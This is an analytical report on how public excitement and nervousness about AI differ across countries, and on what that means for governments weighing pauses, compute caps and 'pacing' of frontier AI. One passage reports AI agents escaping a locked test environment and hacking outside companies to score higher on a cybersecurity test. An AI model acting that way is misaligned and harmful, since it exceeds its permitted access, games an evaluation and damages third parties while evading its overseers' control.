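# Cross-national differences in public optimism and fear about AI, and what they imply for support for pauses and caps

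## Pauses, caps and governments behind the AI frontier

In international surveys, people in countries that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, such as India and Indonesia, are generally more enthusiastic about artificial intelligence (AI) than people in high-income Western countries, often by tens of percentage points. This difference became politically important in 2026, when staff and then chief executives of the leading American AI companies began asking governments for the means to slow the development of the most advanced systems.

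Most governments have no leading AI company at home. They cannot slow the leaders directly, but they can back or oppose a limit on companies in other countries, and they answer to a public with its own opinions about AI. Whether backing a limit would help or hurt such a government in domestic politics has to be judged country by country, starting with definitions of terms that people use loosely.

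### The frontier and the countries behind it

The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few companies that build them, nearly all in the United States and China. At the end of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) also lists Meta among the builders of frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November essay that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). He estimated that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months (reported in Parekh's newsletter post *AI*, 2026). This section therefore treats China as the runner-up and does not count it among the countries behind the frontier.

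A government is behind the frontier if its country hosts none of the leading AI developers. This describes nearly every government, including those of wealthy countries such as Britain, Canada and South Korea and emerging economies such as India and Brazil. Foreign-policy analysts tend to write about "middle powers" instead, a narrower term that leaves out small and poor countries, whose governments also have publics to answer to. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) counts Britain as a middle power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

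Britain is hard to classify. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, and SiliconANGLE's list of frontier companies includes a London start-up, Inherent Laboratories. But DeepMind belongs to an American company and Inherent is not one of the leaders, so Britain counts as behind the frontier, with some reservation.

In June 2026, governments behind the AI frontier saw how quickly the United States could cut off their access to advanced models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), recounts that Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the more limited public version. It also kept OpenAI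 from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. Washington later lifted both restrictions.

Some governments have responded by trying to build national AI systems. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, David Lametti, Canada's UN ambassador, says the country has given up on a comprehensive AI law in favour of domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues. A government that has promised its voters national AI would have to explain to them why it supports a limit on AI.

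### What a pause stops and what a cap stops

A pause is a halt to building AI systems more capable than today's, either for a set time or until a condition is met. The best-known call for one is an open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of technology. Its signers, including Elon Musk, asked for an immediate halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but AI companies carried on training.

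A cap is a lasting upper limit on AI development, for example on the computing power that a company may use to train one system. The most fully worked-out version is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. They measure training in FLOP, the count of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. Under their treaty:

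- Nobody may train a system with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and works under monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

Some existing models took more computing to train than the upper line would allow. By the proposal's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could go on using existing models, but no company could train another on that scale. Because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing, the treaty would also restrict research. The rules would reach beyond the big laboratories, since the draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a university or a medium-sized firm in São Paulo could own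 them.

Some proposals fall between the two definitions. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Like a pause, this is a conditional halt, but on paper it would let companies go well past today's systems first. Scher and colleagues intend their own cap to last until somebody solves the safety problem, which they think could take decades, long enough to seem permanent to a voter.

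### The proposals of 2026

The companies say they want "pacing", a weaker measure than either a pause or a cap. The immediate background was an accident at OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the episode had forced the company to pause its own training.

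A week later, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, by SiliconANGLE's count, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). The signers worry that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, while each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government, and no other, to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not ask for a stop or a pause. They also leave open when anyone should use the tools.

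In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to build its successors much faster since the summer, and a more capable swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could have done catastrophic damage. The essay proposes three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei adds that pacing does not mean halting, and that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

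Altman and Musk welcomed the essay, but the two governments that matter most, the US and China, did not. Leicht and Singer, writing days later, describe President Trump as uninterested and quote China's foreign ministry dismissing the call as "fearmongering". Singer thinks Beijing's position may change, though, once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

The most detailed plan came on November 30 in Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlines legislation for frontier companies that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and pacing itself. Under the speed limit, which is the new element, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits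 Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), while Anthropic has for now imposed only 14 days on itself. The company has also paused temporarily on its own, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and safe development is possible. But in Parekh's summary, the fifth principle would block the training or deployment of a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching gains in safety. A company that could not show those gains would in effect have to pause at the threshold until it could.

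Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that racing for market share is dangerous but objects to the plan because Amodei's company is currently winning the race and the industry should not police itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legislation but thinks even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate" to the danger. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website, the lead sponsors of three American state AI safety laws said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

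### Why governments without a leading laboratory matter

All these people are mainly addressing the US government, and secondarily China's. In the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council. Other countries would join because they came to see the risk, because membership brought security and access to AI infrastructure, or, failing that, because of economic sanctions. It is therefore fair to ask why public opinion in a country like Brazil matters.

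The same paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses because the field moves fast. If they are anywhere near right, a limit that doesn't cover the rest of the world would delay other developers a little and give companies a reason to move to places where it doesn't apply.

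A few governments have much more influence over AI than their AI companies would suggest, because of their place in the supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, the Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and South Korea produces much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Enforcing a cap on computing depends on knowing where the chips are, so these countries would have to help. Winter-Levy and co-authors advise middle powers to look for chokepoints like these to make sure the United States does not cut them off.

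Control over market access gives governments less influence. A government can in principle bar companies from selling models at home unless they follow a limit, and losing a large country's market would cost them money. But the events of June 2026 showed countries depending on the companies instead, and a small country that shuts out American models mostly hurts itself.

Governments behind the frontier also hold a majority in the UN General Assembly, where the United States and China have two of the 193 votes. Its resolutions do not bind states as treaties do, but these governments can use their majority to call for negotiations on a limit or to denounce one as a deal rigged by two powers.

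Legitimacy is harder to measure. Karpf's question about who should set the pace applies to governments as much as to companies. Amodei writes that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology, and the 2025 statement makes public support a condition for lifting its prohibition, but neither specifies which countries' publics count. People could easily resent a rule written by American and Chinese officials that decides what an Indian hospital or a Korean start-up may build, and governments will not try very hard to enforce a rule that people resent.

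### Two rival predictions

Consent of that kind costs a government something at home only if its voters object. There are two views of whether they would.

One view is that enthusiastic publics will punish a government that backs limits on AI. Where people associate AI with better jobs, cheaper medical advice and a chance to catch up with richer countries, a minister who agrees to a cap seems to be giving up those benefits. The opposition can add that a freeze would keep today's leaders ahead permanently. If this view is right, surveys of excitement and fear are almost enough to judge the political risk of backing a limit, which would be high in India and fairly low in Britain.

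The other view is that people can be enthusiastic about AI products and still support limits on the most advanced systems. Similarly, people who depend on medicines generally still want a regulator to license them. Someone who likes the chatbot on their phone has not expressed an opinion about a model that no company has trained yet. The proposals are compatible with this view, since Scher and colleagues would keep current applications available and Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

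The two camps disagree about whether people who hear of a limit on AI think of the tools they use now or of future systems. The second view has a weakness, because some enthusiasts are excited about those future systems. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo beneficial capabilities. Someone who expects a cure from the next generation of models has something to lose from a ban on building them. Both views may be partly right, the first about a strict cap and the second about a 60-day wait.

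These two possibilities predict different answers to survey questions. If enthusiasts reject limits, support for a limit should fall as excitement rises, both across countries and among individuals in the same country. If people can be excited about AI and still favor limits, support should fall little or not at all. Even then, a government might gain nothing by acting, since voters can approve of a policy without caring about it.

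To test this for a particular country, a researcher would first collect surveys of excitement and fear there and check that the results are comparable with those from elsewhere. The second step is to explain why the public feels as it does, because people who hope AI will help their country catch up may respond to a cap differently from people who like a handy app. The third is to find what people have said about restraining AI, and to specify whom the proposal binds and what those bound by it get in return. The last is to ask whether public opinion would influence the government at all. India and Brazil, which are emerging economies, and South Korea and Britain, which are wealthy, would make a reasonable trial of the method.

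## Collecting the survey evidence on optimism and fear

Ipsos, a French market-research company, asks people in about thirty countries every year whether AI excites them and whether it makes them nervous. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American institute, asks people to weigh concern against excitement, while the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG have asked about trust in AI as well as hope and worry. Gallup, the American polling company, published a 37-country survey in September 2026. The same public can look hopeful in one survey and anxious in another, so it is best to check all of them when judging a particular country.

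### The Ipsos AI Monitor

Ipsos has run its AI Monitor survey since 2022. In March and April 2026 it asked 23,532 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed with each of a list of statements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI from a Stanford University institute, prints the wording. One statement is that products and services using AI "make me excited", and another is that they "make me nervous". A country's excited share and nervous share are the percentages of its respondents who agree with each.

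In 2026, 83% of respondents in China and 79% in India said they were excited, compared with 29% in Britain and 26% in Canada. The share who said they were nervous was 67% in both Canada and Australia, 63% in India, 31% in Japan and 30% in Israel. India is therefore near the top on both feelings. Its two shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of Indian respondents must have said they were both excited and nervous. In Canada, at most 26% could have said both.

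The statements are about products and services, which most people will take to mean the chatbots and phone features they already know. Answers to other Ipsos questions are consistent with this. In the 2025 round, according to Stanford HAI, 56% of respondents expected AI to cut the time they need to get things done, but they were less sure that it would help their country's economy or job market. Only 40% thought it would make their own job better, and only 33% did in the United States. So the excited share is more useful to a government considering restrictions on everyday tools than to one considering caps on future systems.

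Ipsos covers poor countries thinly. Its 2025 round included only one African country, South Africa, and no country that the World Bank classes as low-income.

### Pew's surveys of 2025 and 2026

Pew uses a single question to ask whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It labels people who choose the first answer "mainly concerned" and people who choose the second "mainly excited", so no one is in both groups.

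*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. All the samples are nationally representative. Pew phoned people in thirteen countries, all of them wealthy, and interviewed face to face in ten, including all nine emerging economies. The survey includes Kenya and Nigeria, which Ipsos leaves out.

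Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were mainly concerned about AI, 16% were mainly excited, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. The share who were mainly concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. Israel had the largest share who were mainly excited, at 29%.

Pew also asked how much people had heard about AI. Awareness rises steeply with national income, and its correlation with GDP per person is 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In Japan, 53% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. In India and Kenya, fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Kenyan figures on excitement therefore largely reflect the first impressions of people who have heard very little about AI, and a campaign for or against a limit could change those impressions quickly.

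Pew repeated the survey in 2026 in 37 high- and middle-income countries (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). It questioned more than 50,000 people between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Concern was again most widespread in the high-income countries. The mainly concerned shares were largest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (52% each) and Canada (50%), according to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency АПН. The summary also reports that the mainly excited outnumber the mainly concerned in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh. In Bangladesh only 10% were mainly excited, so roughly four in five people must have chosen the middle answer or none at all.

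The new round adds questions about the economy. In every country except Nigeria, more people expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them. The share expecting fewer jobs is 76% in Australia and South Korea, 71% in the United States and 61% in Britain and Canada. In Nigeria, 27% expect more jobs and 26% expect fewer. In all 37 countries, more people think AI will widen the gap between rich and poor than think it will narrow it. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) notes that the expectation of job losses is more common in high-income than in middle-income countries.

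### The Melbourne and KPMG study

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, more countries than Ipsos or Pew. Their main measure is whether people are willing to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their output or giving them information. Overall, 46% of people were willing, including 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. A difference remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

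They also asked about each emotion separately, and 68% of people said they were optimistic about AI while 61% said they were worried. Worry was the dominant emotion in many advanced economies, and optimism was dominant in the emerging ones. In the advanced economies, 38% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 37% thought the risks were greater, and 25% thought the two were balanced. In the emerging economies, half thought the benefits were greater.

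Melbourne and KPMG name six emerging economies where use, trust and positive feeling are consistently strong: China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The World Bank classes Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as high-income, so some of the enthusiasm credited to emerging economies comes from rich Gulf states. Israel, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia are exceptions among the wealthy countries in the study, with comparatively high trust. The interviews took place online, so the sample in a country like Nigeria is more urban and better educated than the population.

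| Survey | Interviews | Countries | People | What it asks about feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | March to April 2026 | 32 | 23,532 | Agree or disagree that AI products make me excited; separately, that they make me nervous |
| Pew 2025, by Poushter and colleagues | January to June 2025 | 25 | 33,356 | Choose one: more concerned, more excited, or equally both |
| Pew 2026, by Lippert | February to June 2026 | 37 | Over 50,000 | The same choice |
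| Melbourne and KPMG, by Gillespie and colleagues | Published in 2025 | 47 | 48,340 | Willingness to trust AI; optimism and worry, separately |

### Other polls, and the poorest countries

Five days after Pew reported more concern than excitement about AI in most of its 37 countries, Gallup published more positive results. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) adds that worry is high in the Western countries. The two lists of countries differ, but the results more likely diverge because the surveys counted different things. Someone who feels both hopeful and uneasy can easily tell one interviewer that their feelings are positive and another that they are equally concerned and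 excited.

A poll by the research company Public First, which GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, asked a different question, whether AI will make society better or worse, and also found that respondents in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic. The United States and Canada had the highest net shares of negative answers. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI takes control, and this fear is much closer to the case for a pause than nervousness about products is.

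Ipsos (2026) runs a yearly survey in 21 countries for Google, separate from the AI Monitor, that needs careful reading. In the third round, published in January, respondents preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. Google sells AI and paid for the survey, which offered a choice between progress and protection, so we can infer little from the result about whether the same people would accept a safety limit.

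At least one survey contradicts Pew on jobs. According to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*, concern about AI-driven job losses was highest in emerging economies, with net scores of +61 in the Philippines, +40 in India and +36 in Indonesia, against -44 in Sweden and -45 in Estonia. The score was +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income ones and -20 in high-income ones, the reverse of Pew's pattern. Both surveys can be right if Swedes expect AI to remove jobs but trust that they will find other work or live on decent benefits, while Filipinos expect fewer losses but fear them more. The difference matters for the Philippine government because a public that likes AI tools but fears for its jobs might welcome some kinds of limit.

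Low-income countries, such as Ethiopia or Uganda, are nearly absent from the main surveys. Three other sources are worth searching for data on them. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation in more than a hundred countries, has asked whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country. The UN Development Programme surveyed 21 countries for its 2025 *Human Development Report*. Afrobarometer interviews people face to face in dozens of African countries. The questions in these surveys differ somewhat from those of Ipsos and Pew, so their figures can show whether a public leans toward optimism or fear but should not be ranked alongside Ipsos or Pew figures.

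### The gap is wider in excitement than in fear

In the Ipsos figures for 2026, excitement about AI is highest in large emerging economies and lowest in wealthy Western countries, but nervousness hardly differs by income. The share of people who are excited is 57 points higher in China than in Canada. The median nervous share is about 48% in the emerging economies that Ipsos surveyed and about 50% in the wealthy ones. The figures therefore support only half of the common description of emerging economies as hopeful about AI and wealthy ones as afraid of it.

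Nervousness varies widely among wealthy countries. About 30% of people in Japan and Israel are nervous, less than half the share in Canada and Australia, while India is much closer to Canada than to Japan. High nervousness is more typical of wealthy English-speaking countries than of wealthy countries in general. The 2025 round was similar, and Stanford HAI points out that excitement and nervousness were only loosely related across countries. Gillespie and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Melbourne and KPMG survey, which asked about specific harms such as cybercrime, lost privacy and misinformation. They report that people across their countries hold similar views of the risks, although trust differs widely.

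Pew's 2025 survey shows little difference in excitement or concern about AI between emerging and wealthy economies, as classified by World Bank income group. The median share of people who are mainly excited is 16% in both the nine emerging economies and the sixteen wealthy ones. The median share who are mainly concerned is 31% in the emerging economies and 36% in the wealthy ones.

Most of the conflict comes from how the question is asked. Ipsos counts an Indian who is both excited and nervous in both shares, while Pew makes that person choose the middle answer, which leaves them out of the mainly excited share. Pew's question therefore measures the balance between the two feelings, and Ipsos's measures how common each one is. Subtracting the fearful share from the hopeful share brings the surveys closer together. In the Ipsos figures for 2026, excitement exceeds nervousness by 16 points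 in India and trails it by 41 in Canada. In Pew's for 2025, the mainly excited trail the mainly concerned by 3 points in India and 36 in Canada. Both surveys put India far ahead of Canada, by 57 points at Ipsos and 33 at Pew.

Missing answers explain a little more of the gap between emerging and wealthy countries. About a quarter of Indians and a fifth of Nigerians and Turks gave none of Pew's three answers, compared with about 2% of people in the typical wealthy country. Among people who answered, the median share who are mainly concerned rises to 34% in the emerging economies and 37% in the wealthy ones, and the median share who are mainly excited becomes 19% and 16%. Either way, the differences between the two groups are small, and smaller than those within each group.

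The English-speaking pattern appears in Pew's data too. In 2025 the median share of people mainly concerned about AI was 47% across the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain. It was about 34% across the other twelve wealthy countries, close to the 31% in emerging economies. Without the four English-speaking countries, most of the gap in concern between wealthy and emerging economies disappears. Language doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Italy, Greece and Brazil were about as concerned as Australia. But governments in countries such as Sweden and Japan should not assume that their voters feel about AI as Americans do.

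Indians are about as worried about AI as people in English-speaking countries, and much more excited about it. This matters for the politics of a limit because the public in an enthusiastic country can also be worried.

### What has changed since 2022

By Stanford HAI's figures, the average share of people in Ipsos surveys who were nervous about AI rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It has changed little since, at 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Ipsos changed its list of countries over these years, which could explain part of the rise, but a series from a single country suggests that most of it is real. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which tracks answers to the same question over time, shows that 38% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The figure was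 52% again in June 2026. Over the longer run, the share of Americans who were mainly excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

Hope rose at the same time in much of the world. The share of Ipsos respondents who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks went from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025 it rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. People became both more convinced that AI is useful and more uneasy about it. Respondents can report both because the questions are separate.

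Small yearly changes in the averages are weak evidence of shifts in opinion. For 2025, Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports 52% excited and 53% nervous across 30 countries, while Stanford HAI reports 53% excited and 52% nervous. The AI Index includes Chinese data that Ipsos left out of some of its published reports, and adding one very enthusiastic country could account for the difference. A claim that the world has become more nervous than excited would therefore depend on whether China was in the sample.

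Changes within single countries are larger and more useful. India had the sharpest rise in nervousness of any country in the 2025 round, 14 points in a year, while excitement grew by only 2. From 2025 to 2026 the excited share rose by 7 points in South Africa and fell by 8 in both Germany and Britain, where it went from about 37% to 29%. A British minister who relied on the 2025 figure would think the public noticeably more excited about AI than it is.

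Pew's two survey rounds show concern rising slightly in the countries where it was already high. Between 2025 and 2026, the mainly concerned share rose from 45% to 50% in Canada, from 49% to 53% in Australia and from 48% to 52% in Brazil. A change of four or five points in one country is not far above what sampling error can produce, but all three changes are in the same direction. АПН reports that young adults account for much of the growth, most visibly in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Young adults had been more enthusiastic in 2025, when older adults were more likely to be mainly concerned in 18 of the 25 countries. If young adults keep growing more concerned, governments cannot count on enthusiasm increasing as younger generations replace older ones.

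### Quoting one figure as a country's attitude

The most common mistake with these surveys is to treat one number from one survey as a country's attitude to AI. For example, an opponent of a cap can truthfully report that 79% of Indians are excited about AI, while a supporter can report that 63% are nervous. Someone who wants to show that Indians have no strong view can cite Pew's 2025 survey, in which 16% were mainly excited and 19% mainly concerned.

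South Korea had the smallest share of people mainly concerned about AI of all 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, but a year later it tied with Australia for the largest share expecting AI to destroy jobs. A government in Seoul that read only the first result would conclude that it had nothing to gain from backing a limit, and would miss a worry that the opposition could use. Neither question mentions a limit, so for now a careful adviser can only record each figure with its question, date and polling organisation, including the figures that contradict each other.

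## Checking that answers from different countries can be compared

Ipsos and Pew can report very different results for the same country, even if neither makes a mistake, because they survey different groups of people and ask different questions. Before comparing India's figure with Britain's, an adviser has to check who answered, how the pollster asked the question, whether people agreed out of habit, and how many gave no answer. A problem with any of these can produce a gap of ten or twenty points unrelated to what people think of AI.

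### Who answered

Ipsos says its samples in 15 countries, including India, Brazil and South Africa, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. It finds most of its respondents on online panels of people who have signed up to take surveys. These panels rarely include people such as a farm worker in Bihar with a patchy phone signal. Pew interviews people face to face in emerging economies, so respondents there do not need an internet connection.

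A lopsided sample distorts results about AI because the people it leaves out feel differently from the people it includes. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited. In Greece, 20% of these heavy users were mainly concerned, against 52% of people who go online less often. People who have heard more about AI also tend to be more excited. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot about it were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. So the Ipsos figures for India and Brazil probably overstate national excitement, by an unknown amount.

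The Ipsos panel could greatly misstate the share of Indian adults who are excited about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 46% of Indians had heard at least a little about AI. Suppose the Ipsos respondents, 79% of whom were excited, represent that 46%, and the views of the other 54% are unknown. The national share would then be about 36% if nobody in the other group is excited and 90% if everybody is. Neither extreme is plausible, but a panel of people who are online cannot narrow the range by itself.

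Probability samples, in which every adult has a known chance of selection, have weaknesses too. Pew recruits its American panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Only 11% of the people it approached answered the recruitment survey, and the response rate for the June 2025 survey was 3% after counting later refusals and dropouts. To correct for this, Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, race and other traits. Its reported margin of sampling error, 1.6 points, covers only the chance variation that comes from random selection.

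A warning that a sample doesn't represent a country's whole population is usually in the small print, as it is with Ipsos. If a pollster publishes no such warning, the best test is to compare the share of graduates or city-dwellers in the sample with the census.

### How the pollster put the question

Ipsos and Pew ask about slightly different things. Ipsos asks about products and services that use AI. Pew first tells people that AI learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asks about its increased use in daily life. Someone who likes a translation app but dreads automated hiring could honestly give Ipsos an enthusiastic answer and Pew a worried one.

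The form of the question matters at least as much. Pew's guidance on writing questions gives an example from American politics. When asked whether they agreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace, 55% of respondents said yes. When the question offered a choice between military strength and diplomacy, only 33% chose military strength. People can accept an agree-or-disagree statement without giving up an alternative, as a forced choice requires.

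Offering a middle answer also changes the numbers. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews hundreds of studies, including two British polls from 2023 that look contradictory. In one, 48% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 38% thought the opposite, so nearly everyone took a side. In the other, two months earlier, 25% expected a negative effect overall, 14% a positive one and 58% a neutral one. But pessimists outnumbered optimists by almost the same margin in both polls, 10 points in the first and 11 in the second.

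If two polls of one country give very different shares but a similar balance between hope and fear, the most likely cause is the wording of the questions. If one poll finds more hope than fear and the other finds the reverse, the cause is probably something else, such as a different sample or a real change in opinion.

A further drawback of Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", is that it attracts people who feel strongly both ways as well as people who feel little of either. In 2025, 55% of Japanese and 39% of Indians chose it. A year later, only 31% of Ipsos's Japanese respondents said AI products made them nervous, which suggests that many Japanese who choose the middle answer are fairly indifferent. Indians who choose it are more likely to be torn, since Ipsos found large majorities in India both excited and nervous. Because Pew counts these two groups together, its question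 may hide a real difference between countries, just as the Ipsos statements may exaggerate one.

### Yes-saying

Acquiescence, or yes-saying, is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. People do it out of politeness, because they have no firm view, or to finish the survey sooner. The psychologist Jon Krosnick estimated the average effect at about ten percentage points in his 1999 review *Survey Research*, based mostly on American experiments. The effect tends to be stronger among people with less education.

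The tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content is stronger in some countries than in others. Peter Smith (2004), in *Acquiescent Response Bias as an Aspect of Cultural Communication Style*, compared several multinational surveys and found that the same nations tended to score high or low each time, which suggests that the differences did not come only from the topics. Anne-Wil Harzing (2006), in *Response Styles in Cross-National Survey Research*, surveyed students in 26 countries and found more agreement where people put the group before the individual and accept steep hierarchies. Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles*, also found more agreement in less individualist countries, but less in hierarchical ones.

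Because researchers disagree on points like this, there is no agreed national correction to subtract from the Ipsos figures. Yes-saying also doesn't simply follow income. *Response Styles in Rating Scales* (Van Herk and colleagues, 2004) found more of it in Greece, Italy and Spain than in Britain, France and Germany. South Korea is wealthy but scores low on the usual index of individualism, so these studies suggest Koreans should agree more readily than Canadians do.

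The classic way to detect yes-saying is to ask the same people whether they agree with a statement and with its opposite. If 70% of a sample agree that AI excites them and 50% agree that it does not, at least 20% have agreed with both, and the 70% figure is too high. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness, which are not opposites because a person can feel both. The shares agreeing with those two statements add up to 142% in India and 93% in Canada, and India's higher total could reflect yes-saying, mixed feelings or some of each.

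Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share partly corrects for yes-saying. Suppose yes-saying adds 15 points to each Indian share and nothing to the Canadian ones. Without it, India would be 64% excited and 48% nervous, and Canada would stay at 26% and 67%. India's balance is 16 points in favour of excitement either way, because the extra points cancel. But the gap in nervousness between the two countries grows from 4 points to 19. Yes-saying could therefore distort the claim that Indians are about as worried as people in English-speaking countries much more than the claim that they are more positive on balance. The subtraction also assumes that yes-saying inflates both shares equally, but a polite respondent may agree more readily with the cheerful statement.

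Researchers who have each person's answers can better correct for a tendency to agree. They measure how often the person agrees with many unrelated statements, some worded for and some against, and adjust that person's other answers to match. A simpler approach is to avoid agree/disagree statements and ask "how excited, if at all, do you feel?", with answers running from "not at all" to "very". But people in different countries may still read "very" differently. King and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, dealt with this by asking people to rate the same invented characters as well as themselves. In the raw answers, Chinese respondents seemed to have more say in politics than Mexican respondents, but the adjustment reversed the order.

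Yes-saying can also make a survey understate a result. Dreksler and colleagues cite a multinational survey from October 2022 in which 71% disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. Habitual agreement would have lowered that figure, so an adviser has little reason to discount it because of yes-saying.

Pew's 2025 data also provide a rough check on whether Indian respondents were simply being agreeable. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI, 64% trusted the United States, 44% the European Union and 27% China. Respondents who were simply being agreeable would have rated the four more alike. But the question used a scale of trust, and the same people might respond differently when asked to agree with a statement.

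### Missing answers

The people who did not tell Pew how they feel about AI, a quarter of those asked in India, are not a random sample of the population. Poushter and colleagues note that older people were less likely to answer in several countries, including Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. In those three countries, older people who did answer were more often mainly concerned than younger people. If those who did not answer resemble them, the published figures slightly understate concern.

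Some of the missing answers may be due to the interview method. No country that Pew surveyed by phone had more than 6% missing on this question, and no country with face-to-face interviews had less than 5%. Israel, the only wealthy country with face-to-face interviews, had 16% missing, which is closer to Turkey's 20% than to the about 2% typical of other wealthy countries. Because Pew used face-to-face interviews in all its emerging economies, the effects of income and method are almost impossible to separate.

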